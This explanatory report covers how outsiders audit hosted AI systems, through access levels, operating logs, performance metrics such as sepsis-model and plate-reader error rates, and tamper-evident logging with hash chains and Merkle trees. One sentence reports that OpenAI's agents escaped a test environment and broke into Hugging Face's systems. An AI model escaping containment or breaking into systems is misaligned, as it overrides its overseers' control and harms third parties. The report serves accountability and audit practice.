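# Auditing externally hosted AI systems through on-site access and logged performance metrics

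## The parties, the claims and the two kinds of evidence

An externally hosted AI system runs on machines that its auditor, and often the organisation relying on it, does not control. Much commercial AI is supplied this way. The customer sends data over a network, and the supplier's servers run the model and return an answer. An auditor of such a system independently checks claims about it against evidence and reports a conclusion. Some of the evidence comes from direct access, which means testing the live system or working on the premises of the company that runs it. The rest comes from records that the company's software writes while the system operates, and from performance figures that the company computes from those records.

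### A hospital, its vendor and an auditor

A hospital's emergency department might use a triage assistant. A nurse enters an arriving patient's age, symptoms and vital signs, the software sends them to a vendor's servers, and the servers return a suggested level of urgency. The vendor is the operator, the company that runs the system and keeps its logs. The hospital is the client, the organisation that buys or relies on the system. The auditor should not belong to either organisation.

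The hospital sees suggestions one patient at a time and has little other evidence. Published research offers limited help. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 16% of the studies it covered validated the model outside the setting where researchers had built it. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, another 2026 review, found that researchers rarely report ongoing performance checks.

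A dispute in Texas illustrates the hospital's position. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells generative AI software that drafts clinical summaries. At least four major Texas hospitals used it and sent the company their patients' data in real time. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% (hallucinations are things the model has made up). In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The two sides settled without a financial penalty, and the company must now explain its performance figures more clearly. The true rate remained in dispute.

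An auditor cannot copy the assistant and test it elsewhere, because the vendor will not hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. The vendor may not have them, since many vendors rent a model from a larger AI company. Even a copy of the weights would not be the whole system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) lists the parts on which an AI system's behaviour depends, which include the connected tools, the filters and the hosting environment as well as the model. If the filter changes, the nurse may see a different answer from the same model.

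Operators have reasons to limit auditors' access to their systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite trade secrets and personal data, and point out that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and build imitations of a model. These concerns are serious, but an operator could also cite them to hide an embarrassing error rate, and an auditor without access can't tell which is the real reason.

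As the client, the hospital wants to know whether the assistant is safe, but once it has trained its nurses on the product and told its board that waiting times will fall, an unfavourable finding would hurt the hospital too. It also may not be free to share its records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully pass on without consent. The paper also reports that participants at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 complained that they could not see what outside providers did with their data.

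The auditor's own incentives depend largely on who pays. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it, so an auditor working for the hospital would fall here. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines it, though the vendor often chooses and pays that body. If the vendor also sets the scope and the access, and little happens afterwards, Raji and colleagues think the audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firm they were auditing.

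Ghanem and Al-Bander turn the same concern into a scale from 0 to 3. A system that reviews itself scores 0, and a separate firm paid by the operator scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the operator appoints and pays it and it has access rights it can enforce. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two California laws of September 2026 will bar auditors from examining compliance with state law where a financial or employment interest would be likely to impair their objectivity, though neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

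### What an audit may have to establish

Suppose the vendor's contract names the model version and the safety filter, promises that the assistant rates fewer than 1 in 200 patients as less urgent than they are, and promises a log of every suggestion. An auditor may then have to establish four things:

1. The system exists as described. The model, filter and data connections in use are the ones in the vendor's documents.
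2. It performs as reported.
3. The records are complete, so that every event that should be in the log is in it.
4. The findings still hold after the next update.

Financial auditors have long separated existence (whether recorded events happened) from completeness (whether anything is missing from the record). The PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, includes both in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, among the assertions made in a company's accounts. An auditor can test existence by picking an entry in the log and looking for the patient, and completeness by picking a patient from the hospital's own admissions and looking for the entry. Under the standard, an auditor who relies on information that the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.

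Missing entries can make a log misleading even if every remaining entry is true. Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 suggestions in a year and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are dangerously low. Nurses catch and override 600 of these, but a bug in the software deletes the entry for any suggestion a nurse overrides. The log now holds 99,400 suggestions, 400 of them bad. The vendor, in good faith, computes an error rate of 0.4% and reports that it has met its target of 1 in 200. The auditor would not discover the problem by checking entries from the log, because all of them are genuine.

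An auditor can determine whether the assistant performs as reported only if the claim is specific. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners, calls for a claim to identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. "Safe for emergency use" has none of these. The rate of 1 in 200 provides a pass mark, but someone still has to decide which patients count, including whether children and people who arrive by ambulance do, and who determines how urgent a case really was.

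Unlike the other promises, the promise about updates concerns systems that don't exist yet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that a finding should lapse automatically once those conditions fail. The vendor or its own supplier might replace the model. The assistant can also get worse while its software stays the same, if a flu season brings in patients unlike the ones in the test. Brundage and colleagues also hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's leading model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

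An audit draws on evaluation and monitoring and adds a judgement about them. An evaluation tests capability or behaviour, for instance by giving the assistant 500 written-up cases and counting its mistakes. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the study of organisations.) Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in use, such as a daily count of overrides. Rao and colleagues explain that evaluation before release cannot replace monitoring, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which yields observations under particular conditions, from an audit, in which the auditor has to decide whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and say how far the conclusion reaches. A vendor may evaluate its product well and monitor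 it every day, but this does not mean that an outsider has audited it.

### How much the auditor can see

Outside scrutiny of AI began largely without the companies' cooperation. Journalists, academics and civil-society groups found biased results in software for hiring, tenant screening and criminal justice, and their findings led to lawsuits and to products being withdrawn or redesigned. Raji and colleagues, who recount this history, complain that policy then turned to internal audits, which companies commission, carry out and pay for themselves. Outsiders sometimes received legal threats, such as the cease-and-desist order sent to New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising system. By contrast, in every audit scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries, from organic farming to nursing homes, auditors had some way to get confidential information, whether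 by entering a facility, reading its records or obtaining its financial statements.

By early 2024 some AI companies were inviting outside auditors, but mostly only to send queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little, and its terms for kinds of access are still used. Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and seeing only its outputs. With the triage assistant, the auditor would submit invented patients and read the suggestions. White-box access adds the ability to inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access is access to what surrounds the model, including code, documents, data, internal test results and staff. It might reveal that the vendor's engineers already knew the assistant did badly with elderly patients, a weakness that could take a very long time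 to find by guessing at inputs. The paper also describes an arrangement in which the auditor can run any procedure on a model but can't copy it, which partly addresses the operator's worry about theft.

They argue against relying on queries alone because there are far too many possible inputs to try, an auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it without fixing the fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, but treats it only as the necessary minimum. The two positions are compatible. Documents describe the system that the vendor says it runs, while a query reaches a system that is running, though it may not be the one the nurse uses.

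How much access an auditor needs beyond the minimum seems to depend on what the auditor wants to find out, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). Goyal and colleagues have since tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far inside a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than inside access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The models in both tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a hospital product. Still, the task that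 called for inside access was the one with a dishonest developer, which suggests that auditors may need such access more when they can't rely on the developer's honesty.

On-site access can fall under any of these categories. It means working on the operator's premises or inside its internal computing environment, and includes inspection, interviews and supervised retrieval of data. An auditor at the vendor's office may still have no access to the model's weights. But instead of receiving a file that the vendor has prepared, the auditor can watch an engineer run the search and ask about nearby folders.

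### Brief observation and long records

NIST defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. For the triage assistant, one entry might hold the time, the patient's details, the model version, the suggestion and what the nurse did next. A logged metric is a number computed from these entries, such as the share of suggestions that nurses overrode in March.

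According to the PCAOB's standard, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained through others. The standard also lists two limitations of watching people work. The evidence covers only the moment of observation, and people may behave differently because someone is watching. As an example of the second limitation, Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods of inspection.

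AI audits can be very brief. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Embedded evaluators are now starting longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the OpenAI arrangement). However, a hospital's AI vendor is unlikely to host anyone for months.

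The lower the claimed error rate, the more cases an auditor must check, so a short visit is long enough to test only some claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/*p*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 200, an auditor needs about 600 cases without an error, which is a few days' work. Supporting the rate that Pieces advertised, less than 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 error-free summaries. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of reading, or about five years for one clinician.

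Only the operator's records extend that far. By its own count, Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so the cases existed, but the operator holds the records and its claim is the one in doubt. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an ordinary provider's log is safe from tampering by the AI system itself, but not from tampering by the provider or whoever hosts the system. They also point out that protecting a record from alteration does not widen what it covers. If the software saves only the first part of a long exchange, even perfect protection against tampering proves only that the first part is authentic.

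Under the PCAOB's standard for auditing company accounts, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. Likewise, a vendor's log with ten million entries is open to the same doubt as one with ten thousand. The hospital's auditor may have good evidence about a few hundred cases from one week in spring, but only the vendor's claims about the rest of the year.

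## Operating logs and the performance metrics computed from them

The vendor's figures come from log entries written by several programs, often at different companies. Whoever computes a rate from these entries has to decide which events to count.

### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department enters the details of a patient with a tight chest. The hospital's software can record what the nurse typed, when, and under which login. The software then sends a request to the vendor. The vendor's gateway, the program that receives traffic from customers, can record when the request arrived, which account sent it, how long the reply took and whether the request failed.

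Next, the vendor's application assembles the text that the model will process. It adds the system instructions, which are standing directions such as "if in doubt, choose the more urgent level", and it may look up the man's earlier visits through a tool call, which is a request from the AI system to other software. A good log records the version of the instructions, the query and its result, because a bad suggestion may come from an outdated medical record rather than the model. The model server can record the model version, its settings and its raw output. A filter may then alter that output before it leaves the vendor. If the log holds only the final version, an auditor can't tell whether the model or the filter made a mistake. If the vendor rents its model, another company runs the model server, and the vendor may know little about the model beyond the name it used in its request.

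The software at the hospital can record what appeared on the screen and whether the nurse changed it. At 5.40 a blood test shows that the man has had a heart attack. That result goes into the hospital's patient record, which the vendor may never receive, so the vendor may be unable to tell whether the suggestion was right. To match the vendor's record of the suggestion with the test result, both sides need to store the same request number. Otherwise someone has to match entries by patient and time, which can go wrong when a nurse submits the same patient twice.

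Logs from the licence-plate readers used by police in Los Angeles can record one event twice and lack the outcomes of others. The readers are cameras whose software alerts officers when a passing plate matches a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025. Officers could record what they did about an alert from the in-car Axon cameras. About 140 cars also had a Motorola roof camera, and the outcomes of its alerts were not available to the review. When both cameras on a car read the same wanted plate, the officers got two alerts, so a simple count of alerts would include that event twice.

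Clients can keep partial records of their own. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, tell auditors to check that customers collect and review logs of their use of a provider's service. The suggested metrics include the number of calls, response time and error codes. These help detect outages, but a wrong suggestion that arrives on time produces no error code. The assistant could therefore send people with heart attacks to the waiting room while a dashboard showed a success rate of 99.9%.

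### Six metrics and the choices behind them

A well-known hospital study supplies real counts for the usual formulas. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. The model updates the score every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, as Fierce Healthcare reported at the time. They compared the model's scores with patient records for 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. With the alert threshold at 6, within the range that Epic suggested, their totals work out like this:

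| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 caught | 6,128 false alarms |
| No alert | 1,709 missed | 29,775 correctly left alone |

The first three metrics below come from these four cells. The others need further information.

| Metric | Formula | Choice that moves the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | (false alarms + missed cases) ÷ all cases | What counts as an error |
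| Sensitivity | caught ÷ (caught + missed) | The alert threshold, and which cases the analyst excludes |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all cases without the condition, *or* false alarms ÷ all alerts | The denominator |
| Difference between groups | a metric for group A − the same metric for group B | Which metric |
| Override rate | suggestions that staff changed ÷ suggestions shown | What counts as a change, and how soon it must come |
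| Incidents per million requests | 1,000,000 × incidents ÷ requests | What counts as one request |

The Michigan error rate was 20%. If the model had never raised an alert, the rate would have been 6.6%, because only 2,552 of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. When a condition is rare, a system that detects no cases can have a lower overall error rate than one that detects some. The overall rate also gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, although doctors would not.

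Sensitivity was 33%. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more alerts, and the right threshold may differ between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. Measured sensitivity also depends on which patients are excluded. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

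In the 2021 study, the model raised a false alarm in 17% of the hospitalisations without sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. Either figure can correctly be called the false alarm rate. The 17% figure makes the model look better, but the 88% figure reflects what nurses experience when they answer the alerts.

Different metrics can favor different patient groups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version at three Boston-area hospitals. It caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 and only 35% among those under 34, but it also raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis, against less than 1% of the younger ones. An auditor who compared only one of these metrics would miss either the lower detection rate among younger patients or the higher false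 alarm rate among older ones. The 35% is also based on just 19 of 54 cases, so chance alone could easily have moved it by ten percentage points.

An override rate is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Suppose nurses immediately change 60 of 1,000 suggestions and raise the urgency of another 40 patients within the hour, after taking new readings. The override rate is 6% or 10%, depending on whether the later changes count. A nurse who ignores the screen and takes the patient to a doctor may not record an override. A low rate could mean that the suggestions are good, or that nurses don't have time to question them.

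Incidents per million requests are hard to compare between sites because the number of requests per person varies. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical patient generated 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. Suppose every patient had the typical number and each hospital had one incident per 1,000 patients. Michigan would report about 11 incidents per million predictions and MetroHealth about 91, although their patients faced the same risk.

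### Epic's figures and the outside figures

Epic reported in its own documents that the first version of its sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

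In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to the two sides' different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis, and did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that basis by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, which is of little help to the doctors. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. It found that the alerts had identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

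Those results concern a model that Epic released in 2018, and later studies of the same version broadly agree with them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and got 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. For Epic's model of general deterioration, however, Patel and colleagues got a pooled 0.79, almost the same as the company's 0.80.

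Epic released the second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system. This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, so an easier set of patients can't explain the improvement. But all four health systems had tuned the new version to their own historical data, and the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. False alarms remained common, since only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

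Even for the new version, the figure depends on how the analyst defines sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals with three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition for public-health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.94 under the one that US hospitals use for quality reporting. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions. If a contract promised "an AUROC of at least 0.9 for sepsis" without specifying a definition, the model would meet that threshold only under the quality-reporting definition.

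Tuttle and colleagues varied the unit of counting instead. The usual method gives each hospitalisation a single score. For a patient who develops sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. This excludes false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. The researchers also tried a method closer to a nurse's experience, in which they looked at the recent scores every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also counted by prediction rather than by hospitalisation, and their AUROCs stayed at 0.75 or above over windows of 8 to 12 hours. Part of the difference may be because both groups studied locally tuned models and Tuttle and colleagues did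 not.

The number of alerts staff must look into to find one patient with sepsis also depends on the length of the window. Wong and colleagues calculated that it would take 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 if sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted. The longer window suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, while the shorter one is a better guide to whether nurses will start ignoring the alerts.

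### Police recounts of licence-plate alerts

Some clients have done their own recounts. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from its plate readers and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. The cameras had confused similar characters or taken blurry pictures, according to Carscoops (2026), which dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. The cameras' supplier, Flock Safety, has claimed an accuracy of between 93% and 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

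Both figures could be true. Suppose a town's cameras read 10 million plates and get 99% of them right, leaving 100,000 misreads. If 1 misread in 100 happens to match a plate on the hot list, the police receive 1,000 false alerts. If 420 wanted cars also drive past, the cameras read about 416 of them correctly, so 71% of the 1,416 alerts are false. These inputs are invented and can't establish that Flock's claim was accurate, but the example shows that Roseville's recount doesn't refute it, because the company's figure seems to be a rate per plate and Roseville's is a rate per alert. The rate per alert matters more to a driver at risk of a wrongful stop, as do any checks that follow the alert. Roseville says its officers verify every alert and that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

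In Los Angeles the argument was about what counts as an error. The inspector general found 161 alerts from in-car cameras in which the plate matched the hot list but the vehicle was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led officers to recover a stolen vehicle. SAN's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported an error rate of 32.3%, or 161 of these 498 alerts. This rate leaves out alerts on which officers took no action. Officers had also confirmed that the cameras read those 161 plates correctly, so the alerts were failures of the whole system, including the police databases behind the hot list, but not of the cameras. SAN also blamed Flock, although the in-car cameras were Axon's.

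Dividing the 161 alerts by the department's 210.6 million plate reads would also give a misleading rate, of less than one per million. The reads came from every type of camera, but the 161 alerts came only from the type for which officers could record outcomes.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Roseville could check its alerts because each one was logged. A wanted car that passes without triggering an alert doesn't appear in the alert log, and Jalopnik reports that this also happened. The log can therefore show how many alerts were false, but not what share of wanted cars the system caught.

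Hospital data can have the same gap. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that patients who never received treatment could not count as cases. Patients missed by both the model and the doctors therefore didn't lower the model's measured sensitivity. The researchers also warn that alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests that put a patient in the sepsis group, which would make the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues avoided it by collecting scores while no alerts reached clinicians, which an auditor can't do if they arrive after a system has gone live.

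A simplified version of the triage assistant shows how large the bias can be. Suppose it handles 100,000 patients in a year, 2,000 of whom need urgent care. It flags 5,000 patients as urgent, including 1,200 of those 2,000, and misses the other 800. Doctors examine every flagged patient promptly, so all 1,200 correct flags enter the record. Only 80 of the 800 missed patients come back to the same hospital with a diagnosis that exposes the mistake, while the rest recover, go elsewhere or die at home.

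| | True figure | Figure from the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed urgent patients | 800 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60% | 1,200 ÷ 1,280 = 94% |
| Share of all patients rated too low | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The vendor has broken its promise of fewer than 1 in 200, or 0.5%, even though according to the records it has easily kept it. Nobody has deleted an entry or distorted a metric on purpose.

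Delay adds to the problem. If the vendor reports its March figures on 1 April, a patient sent home on 30 March has had only two days to come back. Most of that month's mistakes may still be unknown, and the March count will rise in later months even if the assistant doesn't change. On a chart drawn on a single day, the latest month will tend to look best. An auditor can allow for this by giving every patient the same follow-up period, such as 30 days, and leaving out anyone who hasn't completed it. This works only if the data still exist. Roseville, for instance, permanently deletes its plate-reader data after 60 days to protect drivers' privacy.

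Waiting longer won't reveal the 720 patients who never came back, so the auditor has to estimate their number by looking for mistakes among the patients the assistant didn't flag. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 of those 95,000 patients at random, and clinicians trace what happened to each. They should find about 17 who needed urgent care, which scales up to roughly 800 missed patients and a sensitivity of about 60%. With only 17 cases the estimate is rough, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 74%, but that whole range is well below the 94% in the records.

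## Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

Sampling patients the assistant didn't flag corrects for late and missing outcomes, but the list of those patients still comes from the vendor's log. The log can be wrong in three ways, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | Example from the triage log | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing event | The software never saves a suggestion that a nurse overrode | Compare the log with a record that the operator doesn't control |
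| Altered record | An engineer later changes "routine" to "urgent" | Hash the entries and lodge the result with an outsider |
| Record false when written | The software saves the wrong blood pressure | Check entries against an independent source of truth |

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), companies often offer tamper-evident logs as full audit trails, but these logs address only alteration.

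### Hash chains

A hash function turns an entry of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same entry always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different hash. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two different entries with the same hash is infeasible.

In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the rule as

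C*ᵢ* = H(C*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ X*ᵢ*)

where X*ᵢ* is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end.

Suppose the third entry records that the assistant rated a man with chest pain as routine. He turns out to have had a heart attack, and an engineer changes the entry to "urgent". The new text no longer produces the stored C₃. If the engineer replaces C₃ as well, C₄ stops matching, because it was computed using C₃, and so does every later value. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first entry that doesn't match its stored value.

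An engineer with full access can get round this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer seconds for a log of a million entries. Deleting entries from the end is even easier because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Someone outside the company can detect either change if they already hold a hash from that point in the log or later. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, includes such a chain and acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite.

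Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, consider a machine that can be trusted until an intruder takes it over. Their method prevents the intruder from changing or destroying earlier entries without detection. After each entry, the machine derives a new secret key from the old one and destroys the old one, so the intruder never gets the keys that protected earlier entries. This would help if a hacker broke into the triage vendor's servers, but not if the vendor was dishonest from the start, because it could have kept the first key. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest throughout, and rely on outsiders who repeatedly demand proof.

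### Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million

Proofs from a hash chain are long. To show that one entry belongs to the log, the operator has to supply every link between that entry and the hash that the auditor holds. A Merkle tree gives a much shorter proof. For a log of four entries, the operator builds the tree like this:

1. Hash each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
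3. Join those two and hash them to get the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The root depends on every entry. Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The vendor sends entry 3 along with the hashes h₄ and h₁₂, so the auditor sees only one patient's details. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result equals the root.

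That proof took two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes. A log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach measured a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

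A tree can also show that nobody has rewritten the older part of a growing log. When the four-entry log reaches eight entries, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to a hash covering entries 5 to 8. An auditor who kept the old root needs only that one extra hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged and in order. The vendor could keep two versions of the log and give one root to the hospital and another to the auditor. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach have the outsiders compare the roots they receive, or have the operator publish each root where everyone can see it.

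Certificate Transparency uses the same method for the certificates that browsers rely on to confirm a website's identity. Certificates go into public logs that anyone can check, and the system now covers billions of them, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents. Major browsers reject a certificate without a log's signed promise to include it, so there is little point in issuing one secretly. A triage log lacks this safeguard, because a suggestion appears on the nurse's screen whether or not it was logged.

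### Lodging the root with an outsider

The root has to leave the vendor's control soon after the events. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous suggestion on the afternoon of 3 March. If the vendor sends the auditor a root every midnight, it has a few hours to change the log entry undetected. Waiting to send the first root until the audit begins in June would give the vendor three months, and the tree would still verify after the change.

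*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log stored in the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator. Tamper-resistant hardware is another option if the auditor trusts it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared several places to store a root. They favour a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary, and estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, they think a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler. For one hospital and one vendor, a daily email to the auditor would probably be enough. In their tests on synthetic records, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. But they say the system isn't designed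 to ensure that logs are complete, and can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine are genuine.

A root also doesn't preserve the log. If the vendor loses the March entries, the auditor can show that they existed but can't recover them. The chain in *aiAuthZ* does allow deliberate erasure for privacy. It covers a hash of each entry's content rather than the content itself, so an operator can destroy a patient's details after a set period without breaking the chain. The auditor can still confirm the entry, but can't check whether the suggestion suited the patient.

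### Finding events that never reached the log

Hashing cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In the triage example, a bug left the log with only 99,400 of the assistant's 100,000 suggestions. If the software never saved the other 600, the entries, hashes, signatures and lodged roots are the same as if the assistant had made only 99,400. A test that examines only these must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot establish that the log is complete.

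Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries, depending on when the software assigns them. If each request gets a number on arrival, the 600 missing suggestions leave 600 gaps, but if the software assigns the number only when it saves an entry, the log runs from 1 to 99,400 without a break. An auditor should therefore ask which program assigns the numbers and send a few test requests to see whether each one uses up a number. An operator could also renumber the entries to close the gaps, which is another reason to lodge roots promptly.

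A better test compares the log with a record that the operator doesn't control. For example, the hospital's network gateway, which passes its requests to the vendor, might have counted 100,000 requests. The auditor should match individual request numbers rather than just totals, because 600 missing entries and 600 duplicates would cancel out. A request in the gateway's record but not in the log suggests a missing entry, while a log entry with no matching request may be duplicated or made up. This test also requires every request to pass through the gateway. If some nurses use the assistant on their phones over a mobile network, their requests could be missing from both records.

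Auditors can also check the log against the vendor's bills. The vendor has no financial reason to bill for too few suggestions, so if it billed for 100,000 and logged 99,400, it needs to explain the difference. But if its billing software takes the count from the same log, the two numbers will match even if the log is incomplete.

The company that rents out the model also keeps billing records, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If each suggestion uses 2,000 tokens, the log accounts for 198.8 million tokens, while the invoice lists 200 million. Retries and the vendor's own tests could easily explain this 0.6% gap. Token counts, and cruder measures such as processor time, might reveal that a fifth of the log's entries were missing, but they would not reveal this smaller omission, which includes the suggestions that nurses had to correct.

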